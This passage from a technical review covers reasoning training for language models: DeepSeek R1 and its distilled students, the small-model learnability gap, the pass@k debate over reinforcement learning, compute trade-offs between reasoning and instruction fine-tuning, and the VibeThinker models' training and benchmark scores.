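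| Short facts, Chinese | Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |
| Following format instructions | IFEval | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |
| Chat answers, rated by a model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 87.6 | +17.6 |

The two largest gains are in the subjects where answers are easiest to check. Software repair tasks also come with tests, but R1 improved much less on them. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate. Training with verifiable rewards therefore requires checks that are fast as well as reliable.

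The AlpacaEval gain has a different cause. R1-Zero scored 24.7 percent on that benchmark, and the last version before the final training stage scored 62.1 percent. The rest of the gain came in the final stage, which used trained scorers. DeepSeek built the helpfulness scorer from V3's judgements, using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark judged by a model. Part of R1's lead on such tests may come from training towards that kind of judge.

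Later training stages also lowered some scores. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 versus 71.5 percent) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 versus 78.8 percent).

V3 is an imperfect baseline because, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it had already learned habits of checking and reflection from a model in the R1 series. The gaps in the table therefore probably understate what reasoning training adds to a model that has had none. They also include the effect of R1's longer answers. R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per answer on 366 competition problems from 2024.

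Prior exposure to the test questions cannot explain R1's lead over V3 in mathematics, because R1 also leads on questions published after its training. On 15 AIME questions from 2025, R1 solved 75 percent and V3 solved 22 percent, a wider gap than on the 2024 questions.

### Six students

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. An intermediate version of R1 had written about 600,000 of them, mostly in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek kept only answers that proved correct. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. A typical mathematics example was about 6,100 tokens long. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models.

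| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
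| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but about half as high on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, it scored less than 9 points above random guessing. DeepSeek built its 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students on versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably widened the gap between their results in mathematics and on other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than every student on AIME but matched the largest one on GPQA Diamond.

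Scores rose by 13 to 20 points between the 7-billion-parameter student and the 32-billion one on every test except MATH-500, where they were already close to the maximum. The 70-billion-parameter student did no better than the 32-billion one on mathematics or code, though it came from a different model family. Its only clear advantage was 3 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on specialist knowledge.

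### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

A developer could also train the small model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Guo and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B, the base of their 32-billion-parameter student, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
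| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The amount of information in each example helps explain the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a single score for a whole answer, and that score helps it learn only on questions it can already solve sometimes. In distillation, it gets a target for each of several thousand tokens, including on problems it could not have solved alone.

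Since size and base model were the same, the experiment is good evidence that training on a strong teacher's reasoning helped more than this amount of reinforcement learning. But distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning everywhere, because someone first had to train the 671-billion-parameter teacher. The experiment also did not test the two methods together. Guo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning after distillation to raise scores substantially, and later developers have combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in models such as VibeThinker (covered in a later section). Another section compares the compute needed to distill reasoning with that needed to train a larger model.

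### The learnability gap

Training on a teacher's long reasoning does not help every student model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. They compared training on long solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, with training on short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one.

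The table shows the differences in points, averaged over five mathematics tests. A negative number means the student did better with the short solutions or the small teacher.

| Student | Long minus short solutions | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
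| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and all five larger students did better with long ones. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, because both 3-billion-parameter students already did slightly better with the large teacher.

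One possible reason is that small students copy the style of long reasoning without being able to use it. Training most changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Li and colleagues suspect that small models also lack subject knowledge. Consistent with this, the gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size.

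They also tested a remedy, mixing one long solution with every four short ones. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's average to 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 35.1 with the mixture, 33.1 with short solutions and 32.5 with long ones. These gains are small given how few questions the tests contain. More than half of the Qwen model's 2.5-point lead over short solutions came from three extra correct answers on a 40-question competition.

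Li and colleagues' test method may also have exaggerated the gap. Their students always wrote the most probable next token. Guo and colleagues found that this setting makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more and gives unstable scores, so it could have hurt the students trained on long solutions more than the others.

The gap is not a fixed limit for small models either. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on long reasoning, scored 83.9 percent on MATH-500, well above the best MATH result of Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, 65.8 percent. DeepSeek's student had about a hundred times as many training examples and a base model specialised in mathematics. Small models may need both to benefit from long reasoning.

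Later research has looked for other ways to match the material to the student. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) cuts each long solution down to its opening part and builds the training example from that. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews several more approaches:

- Some researchers increase the length and difficulty of the examples during training.
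- Others use a teacher with a thinking mode and collect its answers with the mode on and off.
- A third group blends a reasoning teacher with one that answers directly. Students usually learn best from an intermediate blend.

The same review cites findings that small student models can get much worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning, and that the strongest teacher is not always the best one. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.5 when it learned from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, about 10 points less than when it learned from an ordinary Qwen model's short solutions. Llama-3.2-3B, however, scored about the same with either teacher.

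### New ability or more reliable answers?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. If it adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however many attempts (k) both get; otherwise, the base model should catch up as k grows.

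One study compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, by nearly 30 points in one comparison. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on mathematics with pictures showed the same pattern.

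Training can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt while lowering its accuracy with many. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has one easy and one hard question. The base model solves the easy one half the time and the hard one 2 percent of the time, so its average is 26 percent with one attempt and over 99 percent with 256. Training raises the easy question to 90 percent but removes the rare approach that solved the hard one. The average rises to 45 percent with one attempt but can't exceed 50 percent with any number of attempts. If training used groups of eight answers, 85 percent of the groups for the hard question would contain no correct answer, so training would do little to preserve that approach.

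Yue and colleagues saw this happen during a training run. The score with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training questions, while the score with 256 attempts fell. The six training algorithms they tried gave similar results. Making the trained model's answers more varied helped a little but did not close the gap.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME questions that each model rarely got right. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. The sample is tiny, but guessing can hardly explain the results on code, where a program must pass a set of tests.

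The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, similar to those it assigned to its own most typical answers. This supports the view that training selects among solutions the base model could already write, but the check covered only two AIME problems.

The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by contrast, stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned ways of solving problems from R1 that its base model lacked. That comparison involves only one student model, which was trained on far more reasoning than the reinforcement learning runs used.

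ProRL, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weakest.

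However, a model that fails every attempt may still have the ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. No finite number of attempts can fully distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. The difference hardly matters to most users, because without a verifier, a model that needs 1,000 attempts is not much more useful than one that never solves the problem.

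The two sets of results may also be compatible. Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training, mostly on mathematics that the base models could already partly do. Longer training on unfamiliar tasks leaves more room for new skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, usually a progression from easier to harder problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This could work because a problem that the model never solves gives no training signal, but practice on easier ones may raise its success rate on that problem just above zero, so that the model can start learning from it. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

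## Training a small model to reason or training a larger one

DeepSeek's student models show that a small model can learn a lot from a reasoning teacher. But reasoning examples are long, and the compute used to train on them could instead fine-tune a larger model on short answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses of compute.

The first version of the paper, *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, came out in September 2025 and used 12 benchmarks; the later version used 18. Its abstract stressed that student models trained to reason often match much larger ones trained on short answers. The revised abstract stresses that the larger model is usually the better use of compute. Both can be true, because the first claim compares models by size and the second by compute.

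### One teacher, two sets of answers

Boizard and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher and gave it every prompt twice, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. In the first version, this produced pairs of answers to 1.3 million general prompts and 300,000 mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned the students, Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on either the thinking or the non-thinking answers. A separate large model graded the students' answers, so a student was less likely to lose points for untidy formatting alone.

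The IFT answers, which the teacher wrote with thinking off, still contain some working. For one limit problem, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters with thinking off, including the main algebraic steps, and 11,225 with thinking on. In mathematics, the experiment therefore compares short working with long working, so its gains are not comparable with those from prompting a model to reason when it would otherwise answer immediately.

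Two other things change along with the answer format, which Boizard and colleagues describe as the only variable. A teacher that reasons before answering presumably gets more answers right, so the students trained on its reasoning learn from better solutions. These students also train on many more tokens and, because each parameter update used a fixed number of tokens, receive many more updates.

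### Results at equal size

In the first version, reasoning students usually scored higher than IFT students of the same size when both were trained on general prompts. The table shows how the result varied with the task and the training prompts.

| Tasks | Benchmarks | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | WinoGrande, OpenBookQA, part of MMLU | Inconsistent gains; IFT competitive below 1.5 billion | Reasoning ahead from 7 billion |
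| General, open-ended | SQuAD, CoQA, IFEval | 3-billion reasoning student close to 14-billion IFT student | Reasoning ahead only at 14 billion |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | AQuA-RAT, parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro | 3-billion reasoning student close to 14-billion IFT student | Reasoning ahead from about 1.5 billion |
| Mathematics, open-ended | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME | 3-billion reasoning student close to 14-billion IFT student | Reasoning ahead from about 1.5 billion |

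These results fit the learnability gap that Li and colleagues found, but here the model size at which reasoning starts to help varies with the task. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter student can already benefit from it.

The smallest students may struggle partly because they do not finish their answers. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on teachers' solutions that ranged from long reasoning to short answers. As the solutions got shorter, the students' accuracy on MATH-500 rose, mostly because fewer answers hit the length limit. Still, the students scored lower than they had before this training in 41 of 54 settings, and in six of the nine settings where the teacher gave only short answers. They had already been instruction-tuned, so they had more existing ability to lose than Boizard and colleagues' base models.

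### Learning to reason from mathematics alone

Small student models that learn to reason only from mathematics do worse on other tasks. Boizard and colleagues found no advantage over instruction fine-tuning (IFT) on general multiple-choice questions below 7 billion parameters, and an advantage on general open-ended tasks only at 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter student matched one trained on general prompts while using less than a quarter as many examples.

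Students with more than 3 billion parameters that were trained on general reasoning before mathematics matched the mathematics specialists and kept their general abilities. The 0.5-billion-parameter student got worse overall, which Boizard and colleagues attribute to too little capacity.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that training can make a larger model worse too. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in three ways: on correct answers that a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote with thinking off, on correct answers it wrote with thinking on, and by reinforcement learning without a teacher's answers. The table gives scores in percent. "Other reasoning" averages tests of science, code, planning and medicine. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long events last. The averages are recalculated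 from the individual scores because two of the paper's printed averages do not match them.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | IFEval | MC-TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| Teacher's direct answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 66.1 |
| Teacher's long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

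Scores on IFEval, the test of format instructions, fell by about 27 points whether or not the teacher's answers contained long reasoning, so long reasoning cannot be the whole cause of the damage. Only the fall on MC-TACO was specific to long reasoning.

Some of the losses may also occur because the models didn't answer in the expected format. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a text contains invented claims, the two distilled models scored 2 to 3 percent, far below what guessing yes or no should score.

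Reinforcement learning avoided these losses. The model learns from answers it wrote itself, and Huan and colleagues found that its token probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's. They saw a similar difference between the two kinds of training across more than 20 published reasoning models, although those models also differ in other ways.

### Results at equal compute

The reasoning answers in the revised paper are 5 to 20 times as long as the IFT answers. By the 6-FLOP rule, fine-tuning a student on answers 12 times as long takes as much compute as fine-tuning an IFT student 12 times its size, if both see the same prompts.

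Suppose an average IFT example is 400 tokens long and an average reasoning example is 12 times as long, or 4,800 tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter IFT student then takes 6 × 7 billion × 400, or about 17 trillion FLOPs per example. Training a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student takes 6 × 3 billion × 4,800, or about 86 trillion, about five times as much. That extra compute is hard to justify on general multiple-choice questions, where reasoning gave inconsistent gains.

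The larger student also needs less compute per answer on these questions. In the first version, reasoning multiplied the compute per answer by about 10 to 15 on general multiple-choice tasks. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning student would therefore need about as much compute per answer as an IFT student with 30 to 45 billion parameters, or four to six times as much as the 7-billion-parameter IFT student.

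The choice is closer in open-ended mathematics. Reasoning multiplied the compute per answer on open-ended tasks by about 7, so the 3-billion-parameter reasoning student would use about 1.5 times as much compute as the 14-billion-parameter IFT student for a similar score. But at 16-bit precision, the smaller model's parameters take up 6 gigabytes instead of 28, which may matter more to someone who wants to run it on a laptop.

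All these comparisons count only the compute used in fine-tuning. They assume that someone else has already pretrained the larger model, as Alibaba had, and that the developer can download it. A developer who had to pretrain either model on 10 trillion tokens would need an extra 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs to go from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 1.3 million reasoning examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times less.

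### Which models reach the frontier

Boizard and colleagues compare models' scores and compute using a Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other tested model scores at least as high for less compute. IFT students are on or near the frontier in most configurations, while reasoning students reach it only on open-ended tasks and only with at least 7 billion parameters.

The range of student sizes helps explain why only the larger reasoning students reach it. The next table shows the size, in billions of parameters, at which an IFT student would use as much fine-tuning compute as each reasoning student.

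| Reasoning student | Answers 5 times as long | 12 times as long | 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 60 |
| 7 | 35 | 84 | 140 |
| 14 | 70 | 168 | 280 |

The largest IFT student had 14 billion parameters. If reasoning answers were 12 times as long, only the smallest reasoning student could be compared with an IFT student that used as much compute. No IFT student used as much compute as the 7- or 14-billion-parameter reasoning students at any answer length in the table, so these students could reach the frontier just by scoring higher than every IFT student.

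The evidence for IFT at equal training compute is thus direct only for small reasoning students. For larger ones, it depends on how IFT scores would continue to rise. In the first version, Boizard and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores, with x as the compute per answer:

accuracy = α + β(1 − e^(−γx^δ))

The curve levels off at α + β, which Boizard and colleagues capped at the teacher's accuracy. It has four adjustable constants and was fitted to only five student sizes, so it is weak evidence about how an IFT student with 84 billion parameters would score. IFT scores did start to level off earlier than reasoning scores. Boizard and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether reasoning students do better at larger sizes would require students above 14 billion parameters.

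Two results in the first version are hard to reconcile. Students trained only on reasoning never reach the training frontier, while those trained on a mixture of reasoning and direct answers do. Yet accuracy on open-ended tasks reportedly rose with the share of reasoning examples at every student size. If so, the 14-billion-parameter student trained only on reasoning should have had the highest score on those tasks, and the model with the highest score is on the frontier however much training it took.

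### Does the answer format matter more than the subject?

Boizard and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice ones. Subject also affects the gain in accuracy, since student models trained on general prompts improved more consistently on multiple-choice mathematics than on general multiple-choice questions. Guessing makes the measured gain on multiple-choice tests smaller. If a model solves a share s of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75s, so solving another 20 percent of the questions adds 15 percentage points.

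The claim is better supported for efficiency, because reasoning reaches the frontier only on open-ended tasks. However, the first version suggests that the effect of format on efficiency depends on the subject. As student models grew, the compute needed for reasoning answers rose slightly more slowly than that for IFT answers on both kinds of open-ended task and on multiple-choice mathematics. It rose faster only on general multiple-choice questions.

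The benchmarks also differ in how much outside knowledge they require. SQuAD and CoQA count as open-ended, but the student only has to find the answer in a passage. OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, requires everyday scientific knowledge that the question does not supply. A cleaner test would give the same students the same questions with and without the answer options.

### Mixing reasoning with direct answers

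A developer can combine both kinds of example. In the revised paper, students that trained first on IFT answers and then on reasoning, with reasoning making up 25 to 50 percent of the examples, got most of the accuracy benefit for much less compute. If reasoning answers are 12 times as long as IFT answers, a 25 percent share takes 0.75 + 0.25 × 12, or 3.75, times as much compute as IFT alone. A 50 percent share takes 6.5 times as much, and pure reasoning takes 12 times as much. The mixtures therefore use about 69 and 46 percent less compute than pure reasoning, but fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter student with a 25 percent share still takes about as much compute as fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter student on IFT alone.

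The best share of reasoning examples depends on the task. In the first version, accuracy stopped improving at a 25 percent share on general multiple-choice questions and at 75 percent on multiple-choice mathematics, but was still rising at 100 percent on open-ended tasks. Starting with IFT examples gave higher accuracy than training only on reasoning examples in just one case, the 0.5-billion-parameter student on general multiple-choice questions, and that student did best there with no reasoning examples.

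Boizard and colleagues also shuffled IFT and reasoning examples together. With 25 to 50 percent reasoning examples, the students did much better in mathematics than with IFT alone and still wrote short answers, which would save compute on every use. But the results varied erratically with the percentage of reasoning examples, and above 50 percent the students abruptly switched to long answers.

Other researchers have found that training on reasoning examples can improve a model's answers when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained three models from the same base, one on reasoning examples, one on direct answers and one on both. With thinking off, the model trained on both was more accurate than the one trained on direct answers, but it wrote much more. With thinking on, it did about as well as the model trained only on reasoning examples.

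Larger models seem better able to use what they learn from reasoning data without writing out the reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on reasoning data and had them answer without thinking. As model size increased, their scores came steadily closer to those of the original models with thinking enabled. The smaller models still lost noticeable accuracy on competition mathematics, where Boizard and colleagues' student models gained most from long reasoning.

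### Why wrong answers are longer

The reasoning students' wrong answers were longer on average than their right ones, but length may not have caused the mistakes, since hard questions can lead to both longer answers and more errors. Suppose a student answers the easy half of a test in 1,000 tokens per question and gets 90 percent right, and answers the hard half in 5,000 tokens per question and gets 30 percent right. Its wrong answers will average 4,500 tokens and its right ones 2,000, even if writing more never lowers accuracy.

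*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models often continue after reaching a correct answer and sometimes change it to a wrong one. But when Boizard and colleagues cut answers off at a fixed length, accuracy fell too much to justify the shorter answers. Doubling the limit from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens raised scores on some mathematics tests, although the student models had never trained on examples that long. So at least some of the long answers were unfinished attempts that could still have succeeded.

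### How far the comparison extends

The teacher and all the students in the first version were Alibaba's Qwen models, so other model families might give different results. Boizard and colleagues have released the paired answers and several of the trained students, which others can use to check the results.

A more serious limitation is that every student learned only by imitating a teacher, without reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning could produce similar gains in mathematics with less harm to performance on other tasks. It needs no teacher, but the comparison would also have to include the compute used for the student's own attempts.

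Small reasoning models do better in comparisons of finished models. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with long reasoning often matched models of more than 30 billion while using less compute per answer. Mixture-of-experts models did best, particularly on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, because they use less compute per token. The models come from different developers with different training data and methods, so part of the small models' advantage may come from better training. The comparison also leaves out training compute, the measure on which long reasoning did worst in Boizard and colleagues' experiment.

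## Very small models with high scores in mathematics, coding and puzzles

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate R1, scored 28.9 percent on the 2024 AIME. The Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train VibeThinker-1.5B, a model of the same size. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 80.3 percent on the same test, slightly above the 79.8 percent of R1, which has almost 450 times as many parameters. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from June 2026 that is twice the size and scores close to some of the largest models in competition mathematics.

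The Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has about 7 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than either. It cannot read or write text, and it solves only the type of puzzle it trained on.

### How Weibo trained VibeThinker

Both VibeThinker models start from small models that Alibaba had already pretrained, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Weibo trained the larger one in four stages:

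1. Fine-tuning on examples in mathematics, code, science, chat and instruction following, with stronger teacher models supplying the reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in mathematics, then code, then science.
3. Self-distillation, which here means fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model itself wrote during reinforcement learning.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning on following instructions.

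Weibo kept fine-tuned versions with a high pass@k, to give reinforcement learning more correct solutions to strengthen. Developers often keep the version that is most accurate with one attempt. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested saved versions on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, picked the best version for each subject and averaged the parameters of the four. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they also kept several different solutions to each problem in the training data. They finished fine-tuning that model on only hard problems, which had solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and which VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong at least six times out of eight.

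For reinforcement learning, Weibo modified GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, to concentrate on problems the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, the method multiplies each answer's advantage by

weight = e^(−λD), where D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

D is zero when p is one half and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. The constant λ controls how sharply the weight falls. With λ set to 2 (an invented value), a group with four correct answers out of eight keeps its full weight, and a group with one correct answer gets a weight of 0.53. The advantage of that single correct answer then falls from +2.65 to about +1.4.

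After the main mathematics training, Weibo rewarded shorter correct answers slightly more than longer ones. If three correct answers in a group have 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, Weibo's formula changes their rewards from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. Wrong answers still earn 0 whatever their length, and the group's average reward stays the same.

The length limit during training also mattered. VibeThinker-1.5B learned well with a limit that rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers tried a low starting limit on the larger model, it learned to cut its reasoning short and did not fully recover after they raised the limit. They therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

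For self-distillation, the researchers collected solutions from versions of the model saved after training on each subject and discarded the incorrect solutions. They favoured solutions to which the model being trained assigned fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those, but left out the ones with the lowest probabilities, which often contained formatting errors or other noise.

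Xu and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for VibeThinker-1.5B cost $7,800, or 3,900 GPU hours at $2 each. That is less than 3 percent of DeepSeek's figure for R1. Both figures exclude pretraining, and the VibeThinker figure also excludes the computation that teacher models used to write the training examples.

### VibeThinker-3B against much larger models

The table gives scores in percent from Xu and colleagues' report. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The larger models in the table were not the newest even in June 2026.

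| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B, 32 attempts with checks | 3 billion | 97.1 | 80.6 | – | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion (17 billion active) | 91.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
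| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

AIME 2026 hardly separates these models, because the five large ones differ by only 4 points, or just over one question. On IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B with single attempts scores 2 to 7 points below the large models but 28 points above Qwen3.5-4B. On GPQA Diamond, it scores 12 to 22 points below the large models and 6 points below Qwen3.5-4B.

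Coding results depend on the difficulty of the test. On LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B comes within about 7 points of every large model in the table. On OJBench, a harder set of competition programming problems, it scores 38.6 percent, against 48.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, 55.0 for GLM-5 and 58.8 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The second row of the table uses a method that Weibo calls claim-level reliability assessment. The model solves a problem 32 times and extracts five important claims from each solution. It then tries to refute each claim and marks it as accepted or rejected. Each solution's weight is the share of its claims that were accepted, raised to the fifth power, and the method picks the answer whose solutions have the largest total weight. A solution has a weight of 1 if all five claims are accepted, 0.33 if four are, and 0.08 if three are. One solution with five accepted claims therefore outweighs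 twelve with three each.

The method added about 3 points on AIME and GPQA Diamond and about 4 on IMO-AnswerBench. Plain majority voting over 32 attempts might have produced some of this gain, but Xu and colleagues do not report a score for it. Making 32 attempts can also cancel the small model's advantage in computation. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 132 times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B but activates only 17 billion per token, so by the 2-FLOP rule it needs less than six times as much computation per token. If both models write equally long solutions, 32 attempts by VibeThinker-3B take more than five times as much computation as one by the Qwen model, not counting the claim checks.

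### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain the uneven scores with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. It has four premises:

1. Abilities differ both in how many parameters they need and in what they need them for.
2. Solving checkable problems relies on a few operations that recur from one problem to the next, such as searching for a solution, testing it against conditions, correcting errors and combining steps.
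3. A model can reuse the same parameters for these operations on every problem, so they fit in a small network.
4. Broad knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, so a model needs more parameters to cover more of them.

A well-trained small model could therefore match much larger ones on reasoning that can be checked, but it would still fall behind on questions that require broad knowledge.

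If the scores are sound, 3 billion parameters are enough to do very well in competition mathematics, which many researchers had doubted. This supports the third premise, but only to a limited extent, because the gap to the large models is 10 to 20 points on OJBench, whose problems are also checkable and require little general knowledge.

The evidence on knowledge is weaker because GPQA Diamond tests both knowledge and reasoning and cannot separate the two. Qwen3.5-4B, which has only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B, scored higher on it, so at least part of VibeThinker's shortfall must come from its training or base model rather than its size. A test of plain recall, the subject of the next section, would be more informative.

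Weibo also did not isolate the effect of model size. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 46.7 percent on GPQA Diamond and VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2 percent, but the two models also differed in base model, data and training stages. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one model family the same way and measure how quickly reasoning and recall improve with size.

Another possible explanation is that a small model does well in mathematics because automatic checks let its developers train it so intensively there, whether or not mathematical reasoning is unusually easy to compress. Reasoning tasks that need few facts but have no automatic check, such as finding the flaw in an informal argument, would help distinguish the two explanations. Xu and colleagues report no results on such tasks.

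### How reliable the VibeThinker scores are

Weibo ran the VibeThinker tests itself, and there appears to be no independent rerun. Raschka, an independent researcher, points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the scores for competing models come from published reports and leaderboards, not from running every model with the same test software.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test software. Xu and colleagues list DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student at 15.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, whereas DeepSeek reported 33.8. They list VibeThinker-1.5B's base model at 16.4 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so these models probably often failed to give an answer that the software could read. VibeThinker-1.5B's rise from 16.4 to 46.7 percent therefore overstates how much science it learned. LiveCodeBench v6 also has two versions, one with 131 problems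 and one with 454, and models usually score higher on the larger one. Weibo tested VibeThinker-1.5B on the smaller version and warned that other developers may have used the larger one.

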